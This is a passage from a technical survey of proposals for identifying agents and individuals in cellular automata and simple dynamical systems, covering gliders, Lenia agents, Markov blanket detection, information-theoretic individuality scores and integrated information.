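However, pieces of the moving light also qualify as entities under this measure. The first two steps score 3 bits, and so do the last two, although the two pieces overlap in the middle. Entities selected this way therefore do not form a laminar family, and the measure alone doesn't pick out a whole life. Biehl proves that one can divide a complete history so that every block is an entity, and that every entity is a block in some such division. Blocks within one division can't overlap, but a history may have many such divisions.

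The measure is also hard to compute. Biehl and colleagues tested the idea on a 4 × 4 Game of Life grid, with opposite edges joined and all starting states equally likely. Even there, they used only the partition that separates every value from every other. Calculating the minimum over all partitions would mean comparing more than $10^{37}$ of them for a pattern of 42 values. A positive result for the single partition they used is necessary but not sufficient for integration.

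Biehl and colleagues looked at time steps 8 to 10. A blank history scored 4.9, while the highest-scoring histories reached 81.9 and 85.4. In one history with a moving shape, they searched all patterns that fix 14 of the 16 squares at each step. The best scored 54.4 and the worst 32.5, and in both the chosen squares changed from step to step. When they shifted the starting state down one square, the best pattern's original squares scored 39.8, but shifting those squares down too brought the score back to 54.4. This shows that the measure can follow a change of position. But a pattern that covers 14 of 16 squares is almost the whole world, and they call the results inconclusive about structures that matter for agents.

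### How a pattern can act and perceive

A pattern that covers an organism's whole life already contains everything the organism does, so it is not obvious how the pattern could act. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, solve this by comparing it with entities in other possible histories. An entity performs an action at time $t$ if there is another entity, in another possible history, such that

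- both occupy the same cells at time $t$,
- the rest of the world is in the same state at time $t$ in both histories, and
- the two entities differ at time $t+1$.

The entity's surroundings at time $t$ then do not determine what it does next. The action is a value action if the two entities occupy the same cells at $t+1$ but in different states, and an extent action if they occupy different cells, as when the grasshopper could hop either way. The usual model, which represents the agent and environment as variables $M_t$ and $E_t$, allows only value actions. In that model, an action is possible at time $t$ exactly when the environment's state leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state.

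To define perception, Biehl and Polani take all entities that have the same past up to time $t$ and still exist at $t+1$. They then group together the possible environments at time $t$ that give the same probabilities for the entity's next step, and each group is one perception. If a smell and a light would affect a bacterium's next step in exactly the same way, they would be the same perception.

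The definition of action is broad. If the complete journey of each travelling state on the ring of ten cells counts as an entity, whether the state is on or off, then every travelling light acts at every step, because the rest of the ring doesn't determine whether the light is there. The light has only one perception, since nothing around it affects it. Biehl and Polani recognise that random events can also count as actions, and they rely on the choice of entities, or on a later account of goals, to exclude them.

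Perception also requires a condition called non-interpenetration, under which two entities that have been identical up to some time can't both occur in the same history and then differ. Complete local integration doesn't guarantee this. On the ring, the light's first three steps and its first four steps are both integrated patterns in the same history, and they are identical until the fourth step. Someone would have to choose one as the entity before asking what it perceives.

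### The glider and its border of empty squares

In the Game of Life, a square that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. A glider consists of five "on" squares within a 3 × 3 block. After four steps, the same shape reappears one square further along a diagonal.

Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, argues that a glider includes the dark squares touching its lit ones, because the two groups help to determine each other. The lit squares can produce the glider's next form only if all the squares touching them are off. Beer treats these dark squares as the glider's boundary. The boundary moves with the glider, and no material separates it from the rest of the grid.

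With this definition, 24 squares immediately surround a glider, and they can be in 16,777,216 states. A glider alternates between two basic forms, and Beer worked out the effect of every state on each form. Of these states, 99.57% destroy one form and 99.87% destroy the other. The rest leave a glider, though it may face another way or reverse its direction. The 93,788 survivable states fall into only six classes, grouped by their effect on the glider. Which squares affect the glider also depends on its current form, so it has no fixed set of sensors.

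Beer counts a glider as having survived if a glider in any of 16 forms, including rotations and mirror images, is there at the next step, so a glider that a collision has turned round is still the same glider. The idea comes from the biologists Maturana and Varela, who distinguish a thing's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from the parts that realise them. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) went on to study how glider and environment constrain each other, and used these constraints to derive every possible glider life in small grids.

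Collisions between gliders are harder to handle. If two gliders collide and one emerges, a method that finds gliders separately at each time step needs another rule to decide whether the survivor is one of the original two. Biehl regards this as a reason to evaluate whole patterns across time. But if both original gliders made the survivor more probable, two overlapping histories, each joining one of the originals to the survivor, could both count as integrated. The measure would then give no way to choose between them.

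### Dynamic blanket detection

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, presents an algorithm that infers a moving boundary from data. The algorithm uses Markov blankets defined over whole histories, which avoid the problem of delay in the three-variable chain. But such blankets are everywhere. Every part of a fuse, for example, has one whether or not that part is burning. Beck and Ramstead therefore prefer the boundaries that give the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour.

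The data consist of a set of measurements $y_i(t)$ for each small element $i$ at each time $t$, such as the temperature at one point on a fuse. The algorithm assumes that a few hidden variables drive all of these measurements. For a single object there are three groups: $s$ for the environment, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the object's interior. They change according to

$$\begin{pmatrix}s'\\b'\\z'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{ss}&A_{sb}&0\\A_{bs}&A_{bb}&A_{bz}\\0&A_{zb}&A_{zz}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\b\\z\end{pmatrix}+\text{constant}+\text{noise}$$

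The zeros prevent the environment and interior from affecting each other directly. Each element also has a label at each time, either "environment", "boundary" or "object", and its measurements depend only on the hidden variables of the group with that label. A label can change, but not directly between "environment" and "object", so an element that moves from the environment into the object has to spend some time in the boundary.

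The algorithm has to infer both the labels and the hidden variables. It alternates between estimating the labels from its current estimate of the hidden variables and estimating the hidden variables from the labels, then adjusts the parameters, including the matrix. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system, with 50 rounds of training, and kept the run with the best score. The score rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. The output is a label for every element at every time, the hidden variables, and the rules that govern them. Different histories can give different labels, so the algorithm can in principle follow the grasshopper. The links between the hidden variables also recover something like inputs and outputs, but these are fitted statistical relations that nobody has checked by intervening.

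The tests were small simulations:

| System | Data | Fixed beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle | five hanging balls, with up to three pulled back at the start | one object | object: swinging balls; environment: resting balls; boundary: balls in the moment of collision |
| Burning fuse | fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points and 800 times, for 200 flames | one object; four hidden variables per group; 12 subtypes of label | object: burning zone; boundary: its front and back; environment: burnt and unburnt fuse |
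| Lorenz attractor | one point that circles in one of two lobes and switches chaotically between them | one object | object: near the left lobe; environment: near the right; boundary: crossing between them |
| Particle Lenia | particles that form a cell-like body with a nucleus and membrane | 11 objects, with two hidden variables for each interior and each boundary | five objects |

The fuse is the best example for the method. The method labels the flame as an object, even though the flame moves along the fuse and consists of new material at every moment. When one flame goes out, its label disappears. Some runs instead labeled the burnt fuse behind the flame as the object, but those runs scored lower.

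In the other tests it is less clear that the labels mark out individuals. The swinging ball on one side of the cradle gets the same object label as the ball that later swings out on the other side, so the label follows the motion as it passes from ball to ball. In another common solution, the resting balls are the boundary, and the swinging balls on the two sides are the object and the environment. The Lorenz system has only one element, a single point, so the boundary separates periods in that point's behaviour rather than parts of the system.

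The five objects in Particle Lenia were a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew structures like flagella, its label changed, although most observers would say the same membrane had developed. The algorithm seems to identify kinds of behaviour here, so counting its labels would give the wrong number of individuals.

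Beck and Ramstead claim that the approach removes the need for arbitrary boundaries drawn by the user. The user no longer draws them, but still chooses what to measure, the maximum number of objects and the number of hidden variables. The tested version also assumes linear behaviour and doesn't let the hidden variables influence how labels change. Beck and Ramstead say this version is unreliable for prediction, partly because the labels drift towards a uniform distribution without new data. In general, they regard the labels as useful for prediction and data compression, and don't claim any deeper significance for them.

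### A search for agents in Lenia

In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for laws under which agents would appear. They used Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which a moving body survives by growing at the front while it dies away at the back. They designed one layer of the grid to hold fixed obstacles, and used an automated search to choose the law and the starting pattern for the other layer.

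The search generated a series of goals, each a position for the pattern to reach in 50 steps, usually a little further away than the last. For each goal, it adjusted the law and the starting pattern by gradient descent, making many small changes that each reduced the distance between the result and a disc at the goal. Later goals lay among randomly placed obstacles. A pattern could detect an obstacle only through the damage or distortion the obstacle caused, because the grid contained no sensors.

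To recognise agents automatically, Hamon and colleagues used an agency filter that required a pattern to form a single coherent lump, to last longer than the training runs, and neither to vanish nor to spread without limit. A further filter required it to travel a minimum distance. They measured robustness as the share of trials in which some pattern still passed the agency filter at the end, and called a moving agent "sensorimotor" if it survived more than 95% of trials with obstacles like those in training.

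Ten repetitions of the guided search used about 117,000 simulations in all, and a random search used the same number. The guided search produced 486 moving agents, of which 261 were sensorimotor, and nine of the ten repetitions found at least one. The random search produced 30 moving agents, of which 20 were sensorimotor. The share of moving agents that passed the obstacle test was no higher in the guided search (54% against 67%), though the random search's share is based on only 30 agents. The guided search also found faster agents.

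Hamon and colleagues then put the ten best agents through 45 more tests, each with ten random trials. The agents nearly always survived grids with up to 48 obstacles, and always survived when squares updated at different times. Fast-moving obstacles and strong noise could destroy them. Some agents kept separate bodies when they met others, and some encounters led to reproduction.

These agents respond to their surroundings in a way that travelling lights do not. But the filter only checks whether there is one lump. It doesn't identify which squares belong to the lump or track it through time. If an obstacle destroyed a body and another formed from the remains before the end of the trial, the filter would record a survivor. Hamon and colleagues mention measures of individuality from information theory but consider them hard to apply.

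### The loop-crossing condition for a moving region

The rules in earlier sections that use only fixed links cannot find a glider in the Game of Life, because every square has the same links wherever the glider is. On a grid with its edges joined, the thin-boundary rule admits only single squares and the cohesion rule admits nothing.

The remedy is to use the links that matter in the present state. A link from $i$ to $j$ is active at time $t$ if changing only $i$'s state at that time would change the probabilities for $j$'s next state. In an empty part of the Game of Life, no link is active, because turning on one square doesn't change any square's next state. Many links are active around a glider, so it stands out even though the law is the same everywhere.

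Now let $R_t$ be the set of cells that a candidate agent occupies at time $t$ in a particular history. Each $R_t$ should be connected. The loop clause becomes a requirement that there be cells $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_k$ with an active link from each $v_j$ to $v_{j+1}$ at time $t+j$, such that

$$v_0\in R_t,\qquad v_j\notin R_{t+j}\ \text{for some } j \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } k,\qquad v_k\in R_{t+k}$$

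Influence has to leave the region as it is at one moment and come back to the region as it is later.

This reverses the result for the ring of ten cells. Under the original condition, the fixed region $\{1\}$ qualifies because influence goes round the ring and returns, and it still qualifies if we hold the region fixed. The travelling light doesn't qualify, because each cell affects only the next one, and the light has moved there by then. An isolated glider also fails. If we go through its forms with Beer's border of dark squares included, every active link leads to a square that belongs to the glider at the next step, so the glider affects nothing outside itself. Near other patterns, it can affect its surroundings and be affected in return, so whether it qualifies depends on its history. We could accept any glider that would take part in such a loop in a suitable environment, but this raises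 the same question about possible and actual influence as the paralysed person did.

The restated clause can also be met just by redrawing the region. Suppose a cell simply keeps its own state. If we draw a region that includes the cell, leaves it out for one step and then includes it again, influence seems to leave and return, although only the region we drew has changed. The condition therefore needs a rule for when successive regions belong to the same agent.

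### When successive regions are the same agent

Shared cells are a poor test of whether a region continues an earlier one, since the travelling light never occupies the same cell at two successive steps. Requiring both regions to be of the same kind, as Beer's test for gliders does, depends on a definition of the kind and would separate a caterpillar from the butterfly it becomes. A better test is causal dependence, by which a region continues an earlier one if its state depends mainly on the earlier region's state, rather than on anything outside it. The light passes this test, and so does a bacterium that replaces its molecules a few at a time. The membrane in Particle Lenia would probably count as the same thing before and after it grew flagella.

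When an agent divides, we also have to decide which successor, if any, is the same agent. It seems better to choose the one that carries on more of the earlier region than to say that an agent ends whenever it has two successors, which would imply that a woman ceases to exist when she gives birth. Her body after the birth depends on nearly all of her body before it, while the baby depends on a small part, so she continues and the baby is a new agent. When a bacterium splits into two equal daughters, both depend mainly on the parent, and neither carries on more of it than the other. They can't both be the same agent as the parent, because they would then be the same agent as each other, even after swimming apart. So the parent ends and two agents begin. By the same reasoning, if a glider emerges from a collision and depends equally on the two that collided, it is a third glider.

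## Scoring a region by information and causation

The causal test for whether a region continues an earlier one requires a measure of how much one state depends on another. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, measure this dependence in bits and use it to find individuals in the first place. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could follow without knowing what kind of life to expect there. Several proposals, including theirs, give each candidate region a score and keep those that score well. A score can rank regions, whereas the loop-crossing condition only admits or rejects them.

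### How well a region predicts itself

Divide the substrate into a system $S$ and an environment $E$, and let $S'$ be the system's state one step later. The mutual information $I(S';S,E)$ measures how much the present state of both reveals about $S'$. Krakauer and colleagues split it in two ways:

$$I(S';S,E)=I(S';S)+I(S';E\mid S)=I(S';E)+I(S';S\mid E)$$

The first split credits the system with everything its own state predicts and leaves the environment only the remainder. The second gives the environment the first claim. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, a later version of the work, turn three of these terms into forms of individuality:

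- Organismal individuality, $A^*=I(S';S)$, is what the system's state predicts about its next state.
- Colonial individuality, $A=I(S';S\mid E)$, is what the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- Environmental determination, $nC=I(S';E\mid S)$, is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

A complex organism, which has inherited or learned a lot about its surroundings, should have a high $A^*$. Microbes that regulate themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings should have a high $A$. A vortex that exists only because of a temperature gradient should have a high $nC$.

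Both $A^*$ and $A$ include information that only the system supplies. $A^*$ also includes information that the system and the environment each supply, while $A$ includes information that appears only when one knows both. Researchers disagree about how to measure these components, but the three scores don't depend on which measure is used.

To illustrate the scores, Krakauer and colleagues use a system and an environment with one binary variable each, $s$ and $e$, whose values are $+1$ or $-1$. Leaving out a constant bias term, the system's rule is

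$$P(S'=+1\mid s,e)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\alpha s+\beta e+\gamma se)}}$$

(the $e$ with an exponent is the usual constant, 2.718). Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the system's memory, $\beta$ is the strength of the environment's influence, and $\gamma$ is the strength of an effect that depends on whether the two agree. If one of them is very large and the others are zero, the rule is practically deterministic. The scores in some simple cases, in bits, are:

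| What the system does | Environment | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its state (large $\alpha$) | new coin toss each step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| copies the environment (large $\beta$) | new coin toss each step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| becomes $+1$ if the two agree and $-1$ if they differ (large $\gamma$) | new coin toss each step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| copies the environment (large $\beta$) | keeps its state with probability 0.982 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 |
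| follows both, with noise ($\alpha=\beta=1$) | new coin toss each step | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In the fourth case, the system's present state is the environment's previous one, so it matches the system's next state with probability 0.982. Knowing the present state therefore reduces uncertainty about the next one from 1 bit to 0.13 bits, which gives an $A^*$ of 0.87. Knowing the environment's present state as well removes the remaining 0.13 bits. Once the environment's state is known, the system's state adds no information, so $A$ is zero.

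Krakauer and colleagues interpret this pattern as adaptation, because the system has taken in information about its environment. But a stone whose temperature follows the air's would show the same pattern. The stone has no memory and scores well only because its surroundings change slowly. The organismal score measures prediction, which doesn't require the system's state to cause its next state.

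According to the 2014 version, $A^*-A$ should also be high for colonies, in which the members and the environment jointly determine what happens next. But in the third case, the simplest example of such joint determination, $A^*-A$ is $-1$. The 2020 version avoids this conflict by using $A$ for colonies.

### Why the score keeps growing

To find a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a few variables and adding more until an addition no longer improves the score. They argue that adding a second individual's limbs to an organism is unlikely to improve predictions about the organism. However, the enlarged region's score also includes how well the limbs' current state predicts their future state. Two unconnected cells that each store the result of a coin toss each have an $A^*$ of 1 bit, and together they have 2 bits. Two bacteria at opposite ends of the drop would likewise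 score higher as a pair than either does alone.

Neither $A^*$ nor $A$ ever falls when a region grows. Krakauer and colleagues therefore accept that these scores can't locate precise boundaries, and say that one would need to add a penalty for size. Environmental determination can fall or rise as a region grows, but requiring it to fall with each addition wouldn't reliably locate boundaries either. If the environment affected each bacterium only slightly, the two effects could still add up to a low score for the pair.

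*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to the populations of species in model ecosystems. It counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding any more species would make the prediction worse. Adding species can never lower the plain organismal score, so this rule needs a score that corrects for size. The choice of correction affects where the boundaries fall.

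Someone also has to supply the variables, the length of a time step and a probability distribution over states. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the first two requirements, and hope that the search for individuals will itself reveal suitable variables and time scales. The distribution matters just as much, because it can change the score even when the cell follows the same law. A cell that keeps its state has an $A^*$ of 1 bit if it is equally likely to start on or off, but 0 if it always starts on, because there is then nothing left to predict.

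### Telling copies apart by intervening

One way to reduce the dependence on probabilities is to ask what would happen if someone changed a region's contents. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) does this for deterministic grids such as the Game of Life. It starts from the problem that two identical gliders have the same contents, so no measure of the information in those contents can distinguish them. But changing one glider affects that glider's future and need not affect the other's.

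Doubrovinski measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Take a source region at one time and a target region at the same time or later. Suppose we know the law and the source region's position, and the state of everything outside it. The source "transmits" to the target at level $k$ if two things are true:

- A program of at most $k$ bits can locate the target from this knowledge.
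- For at least three quarters of all possible replacements of the source's contents, a program of at most $k$ bits can recover the replacement from the resulting contents of the target.

The source and target are "separated" at level $k$ if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, the target's contents carry at most $k$ bits of information about the replacement. A short program must be able to locate the target, which prevents us from assembling a target out of scattered cells that happen to have received the information.

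Doubrovinski also requires continuity, meaning a region's contents change by only a few bits per step. Continuity alone is too weak to pick out simple objects, because a moving window of empty squares also satisfies it. The intervention test excludes that window, since changing the object doesn't change the empty squares.

Under the parity rule, a cell's next state depends on whether an odd or even number of cells around it are on. Doubrovinski proves that, under this rule, a square parent with sides of $q$ cells splits into four separated individuals by time $q$. The split persists over a range of $k$ whose width grows in proportion to $q^2$ and measures how distinct the individuals are.

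No algorithm can compute the shortest program in every case. Its length is also defined only up to a constant, so the method is of little use for very small patterns. But Doubrovinski also proves that the intervention tests correspond closely to ordinary information measures computed with all replacements equally likely. This still requires choosing a probability distribution, but only once for all substrates instead of separately for each one. The tests also don't distinguish agents from other things that last. On a ring where every cell copies its left-hand neighbour, a long row of lights transmits its contents perfectly as it travels, without responding to anything.

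### Integrated information and causal borders

Integrated information theory, the theory of consciousness from which neuroscientists took the term "complexes", scores a region by how much its parts depend on one another. A simplified version of its measure works as follows:

1. Take the region in its present state and hold the cells outside it fixed.
2. Use the law to work out the region's next state.
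3. Divide the region into two parts, and replace whatever passes from the first part to the second with random noise.
4. Calculate how much less probable the noise makes the next state from step 2.
5. Repeat this for every division, in both directions, and keep the smallest difference.

For a deterministic law, the score is

$$\varphi(R)=\min_{S\to T}\ \log_2\frac{1}{p_{S\to T}(r')}$$

where $r'$ is the region's next state without noise, and $p_{S\to T}(r')$ is the probability of that state when noise replaces the influence of part $S$ on part $T$. The full theory also considers what the present state implies about the past, and takes account of causes and effects among smaller groups of cells within the region.

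Four cells have the links $a\to b$, $b\to c$, $c\to a$ and $c\to d$, and each cell copies the one that links to it. However we divide $\{a,b,c\}$ in two, exactly one link runs in each direction between the parts. If one of these links carries noise, the receiving cell has the right state only half the time, so the region scores 1 bit. Every other region with at least two cells scores 0, because we can divide it so that nothing passes from one part to the other.

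The loop-crossing condition, by contrast, rejects $\{a,b,c\}$ and admits nine other regions. It requires influence to leave the region and return, whereas integrated information requires influence to circulate inside it. An agent plausibly needs both, so a high integrated information score can't replace the loop-crossing condition.

Measuring a region across its weakest division also solves the problem of growth. The two unconnected cells that keep their states have an organismal score of 2 bits together, but their integrated information is 0, because noise between them changes nothing. Adding a distant bacterium to a region likewise reduces the region's integrated information to nearly zero. Among regions that share cells, the theory keeps only the one with the most integrated information, and the edge of that region is its causal border.

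### Causes inside simulated agents

In *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), Juel, Comolatti and colleagues used a related measure to assess how much of an agent's behaviour comes from inside it. They evolved simulated agents that move left or right at the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide and 35 high, to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. An agent's brain has up to eight binary nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. A sensor turns on when a block is directly above it.

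In the baseline condition, agents had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. In a second condition, agents had the same task but only one sensor. In a third, agents with two sensors had to catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3. For each condition, 50 populations of 100 agents evolved for 30,000 generations, and more successful agents left more offspring.

To find the cause of a motor's state, Juel and colleagues looked one step back for the set of nodes whose states were most strongly tied to it. They measured this strength with a formula like the one above:

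$$\alpha=\min_{\Psi}\log_2\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid y_t)}{p_\Psi(x_{t-1}\mid y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the state to be explained and $x_{t-1}$ is a possible cause. The numerator is the probability of the possible cause given its effect, and the denominator is the same probability after a partition $\Psi$ has split the cause and effect into independent parts. In one example, a sensor and a hidden node that were both on caused a motor to be off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. Juel and colleagues then looked for the causes of those causes, and continued until only sensors remained or they had gone back 15 steps.

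In the two difficult conditions, the causal chains were stronger in total, more varied and longer than in the baseline, as one would expect if those tasks require more memory. In the agents with one sensor, hidden nodes also accounted for a larger share of causal strength, both directly before an action and along the whole chain. In the agents with the harder set of blocks, this share was no larger than in the baseline, but the direct causes of their actions were spread over more nodes.

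The evidence for the one-sensor condition is weaker because only 11 of its 50 populations reached 80% success, compared with 49 in the baseline and 48 with the harder blocks. Juel and colleagues mostly used those 11 populations, which affected every measure of the causal chains. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the chosen agents' success rather than the missing sensor.

Juel and colleagues set the agent's boundary in advance, using "agent" for a "predefined set of nodes". They say that understanding agency more fundamentally would require a way to determine which nodes constitute the agent. They suggest requiring that the system define and maintain its own stable causal borders and that its actions originate within them, and they propose using integrated information to find those borders.

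Such borders might not enclose the whole agent, however. The sensors respond only to blocks, and the program resets the motors before each update, so the motors can't affect the other nodes. In a model of the brain alone, any region containing a sensor or motor therefore scores 0 on the simplified measure, so the causal borders could enclose only hidden nodes. Including the grid in the model would let the motors affect the sensors through the agent's movements, but then the region with the highest score might include part of the grid.

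### Agents that would have acted differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The test gives a yes or no instead of a number, but it does more than the other proposals to identify goals.

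Kenton and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse that can go left or right over ice. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Trying to go right gives the mouse a 70% chance of reaching the cheese, and trying to go left gives it 30%. If someone swaps the cheese probabilities and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start trying to go left.

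The model has two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each of them has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on the others, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's rule for choosing. The test looks for a decision $V$ and a goal $W$ by changing mechanisms one at a time while holding the rest fixed:

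- The mechanism of $V$ must respond to a change in the mechanism of $W$, even if $W$ no longer affects anything else. This shows that $W$ matters for its own sake.
- The response must stop if $V$ no longer affects anything. This shows that $V$ was adapting because of its consequences.

The mouse's choice and the cheese pass both tests. The mouse also adapts to the ice, but it would stop if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position is only a means to the cheese. An algorithm then assigns decisions and goals connected in this way to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm's result is correct under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

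An ordinary thermostat fails the test, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had altered to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with the process of designing it passes. This distinction seems sensible, but it makes the agent's extent depend on how much history one includes.

A more serious objection is that the definition requires variables already divided into objects and mechanisms. In the Game of Life, every square follows the same fixed law, so no square has its own mechanism that someone could alter. Anything like a mouse's decision rule would have to consist of the states of other squares, and the test doesn't identify which ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of a mechanism as something that stays fixed over many repetitions, while object-level variables change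 from one to the next. This might help find mechanisms in a system that hasn't been divided in advance, but someone would still have to specify what counts as a repetition.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omits a goal, the algorithm labels the goal's immediate causes as goals instead. One example in the paper is a learning system made up of a critic, which estimates the value of each action, and an actor, which chooses among them. The algorithm finds two agents in a detailed model of this system but only one in a coarser model. When a human and a robot share a goal, the algorithm wrongly merges them into one agent. Even where it works, it identifies decisions and goals rather than a region. The mouse's goal variable, getting the cheese, concerns something outside its body, so another rule has to determine where the mouse ends.

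### Viability, stable labels and effective actions

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) uses separate tests for whether something is a lasting object and whether it has control over what is outside it. The title refers to the author's Six Birds Theory, which explains large-scale objects through six basic mechanisms, including constraints and the use of resources for repair. An agent must pass three tests.

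The first is viability. To check it, we start with all states that count as safe and remove any state from which no action the agent has the resources to take guarantees that the next state is still in the set. We repeat this until no more states can be removed. If any remain, an agent that starts in one of them can stay safe indefinitely by choosing suitable actions.

The second test concerns packaging, which means describing detailed states by coarser labels that behave like stable objects. Start with a label $x$ and choose the hidden details at random. Let the system run for a fixed number of steps, and write $E(x)$ for the most probable label at the end. The packaging defect is the fraction of labels for which

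$$E(E(x))\neq E(x)$$

A defect of 0 means that the label reached after one run doesn't change after another.

The third test uses feasible empowerment, the largest amount of information that a region's choice of action sequence can transmit to a later state of the outside, counting only sequences the region has the resources to perform. Feasible empowerment is zero if all of these sequences have the same effect.

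Tsiokos ran these tests on small simulated systems. Most of them used a world in which an agent moves around a ring, has a limited budget, and can suffer damage that it may be able to repair:

| What Tsiokos varied | Result |
|---|---|
| only one action available | feasible empowerment of 0 bits |
| an external schedule, treated as the agent's action or as part of the surroundings | 1 bit or 0 bits |
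| repair unavailable or available | packaging defect of 1 or 0 after two steps |
| effect of a move independent of a clock-like phase, or dependent on it | 1.05 bits in both cases for one move; 1.12 or 1.66 bits for two |
| three levels of skill | 0.73, 1.00 and 1.34 bits |

The schedule experiment shows how much the empowerment test depends on knowing the boundary, because the same system has control or none depending on whether the modeller puts the schedule inside the agent. Tsiokos says the study assumes the set of actions rather than discovering it, so the tests assess a proposed agent but don't find one.

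The packaging result is less convincing because the cases with and without repair also differ in movement. The agent without repair always moves right, while the agent with repair stays put to repair itself whenever it is damaged and able to do so. The labels include position, so an agent that moved steadily round a large enough ring would have a defect of 1 even if nothing ever damaged it, since each run would take it further. At the other extreme, a system that always runs down to the same dead state has a defect of 0.

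In another comparison, also over two steps, Tsiokos removed repair from the full version of the world, and the defect fell from 0.333 to 0. The number of viable states fell from 64 to 0, so here only the viability test, not the packaging test, detected the loss of repair.

Tsiokos also varied the chance of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the resources needed for a repair from 0 to 7, and found between 0 and 56 viable states. The viability test counts every possible outcome, however unlikely, so raising the chance of damage from 0.1 to 0.7 can't by itself change which states are viable. Viability depends on whether damage is possible at all and whether the agent has enough resources for a reliable repair.

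### Rocks and the choice of description

All of these approaches can exclude the rock that the loop-crossing condition admits in a fine-grained model. If the rock never changes, its organismal score is 0. If each of its parts keeps its own state, its integrated information is 0. The rock also doesn't adapt when its effects change, and it has no choice of actions.

But the first two results hold only under certain descriptions of the rock. If we consider many rocks with different scratches, each pattern of scratches perfectly predicts its own future state, so the organismal score is high. If the model includes individual atoms, which push on their neighbours, the integrated information may no longer be 0. The other two tests are more reliable here, but someone must first identify the rock's possible actions or policy.

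Changing the time step can also reverse a result. Suppose two cells in a larger substrate swap states at every step, and each is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the other. With one swap per time step, the first cell's current state doesn't help predict its next state, so its organismal score is 0, while the integrated information of the pair is 1 bit. If we look only at every second step, each cell appears to keep its own state. The first cell's organismal score rises to 1 bit, and the pair's integrated information falls to 0.

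A coarser grain can also hide the interaction. If the model records only how many of the two cells are on, that number never changes, so the model does not show the swapping.

The loop-crossing condition also depends on these choices. The first cell meets it with the short time step, because influence goes to the second cell and comes back, but fails it with the longer one. Unlike the information scores, which rank regions more finely, the condition doesn't require a probability distribution over states.

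### The cost of searching

A system of $n$ cells has $2^n-2$ regions to score. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* describes each region in Krakauer and colleagues' approach as a way of reducing many small variables to two, the system and its environment. The scores are also hard to estimate from observations, because a region of $k$ binary cells has $2^k$ possible states, and most of them may never appear in the data.

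Integrated information takes even longer, because each region has many possible divisions. A region of $k$ cells has $2^k-2$ if we count the two directions separately. Adding these up over all regions gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n}{k}(2^k-2)=3^n-3\cdot 2^n+3$$

For eight nodes, as in the simulated brains, the count is 5,796. For 20 cells it is about 3.5 billion, and for 100 about $5\times10^{47}$. The simplified score depends on the present state, so one would have to repeat the calculation whenever that state changed. The fast method for finding complexes doesn't help, because it requires monotonicity, which integrated information lacks.

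It is more practical to choose the candidates with a faster rule and score only those. The cohesion rule, for example, leaves at most 98 candidate regions in a system of a hundred cells. Calculating the integrated information of the larger ones would still be slow, but the simpler scores would be manageable. However, the first rule can exclude regions that would have scored well. For example, the cohesion rule rejects two committees with the same chair without measuring how well each committee's current state predicts its later states.

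## Which level counts when agents contain agents

A honey bee consists of cells, many of which form organs such as her gut and brain, and she belongs to a colony. The cells, the organs, the bee and the colony can all meet the loop-crossing condition. A nerve cell exchanges signals with its neighbours. The gut feeds the wing muscles, which carry the bee to more food. What the bee finds at one flower affects where she flies next, and a colony that empties a meadow of nectar has to forage elsewhere. Since these regions are nested, a laminar family can contain all of them. The thin-boundary and cohesion rules can therefore admit several levels at once, and they give no reason to prefer one.

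### Counting every level or only one

If every level counts, several agents can produce the same movement. When a bee lands on a flower, her muscle cells contract, her flight muscles slow her down, she lands, and the colony gathers food. This is consistent, because an event can have many causes, but it leaves open whose action the landing was and which agent, if any, is responsible for it.

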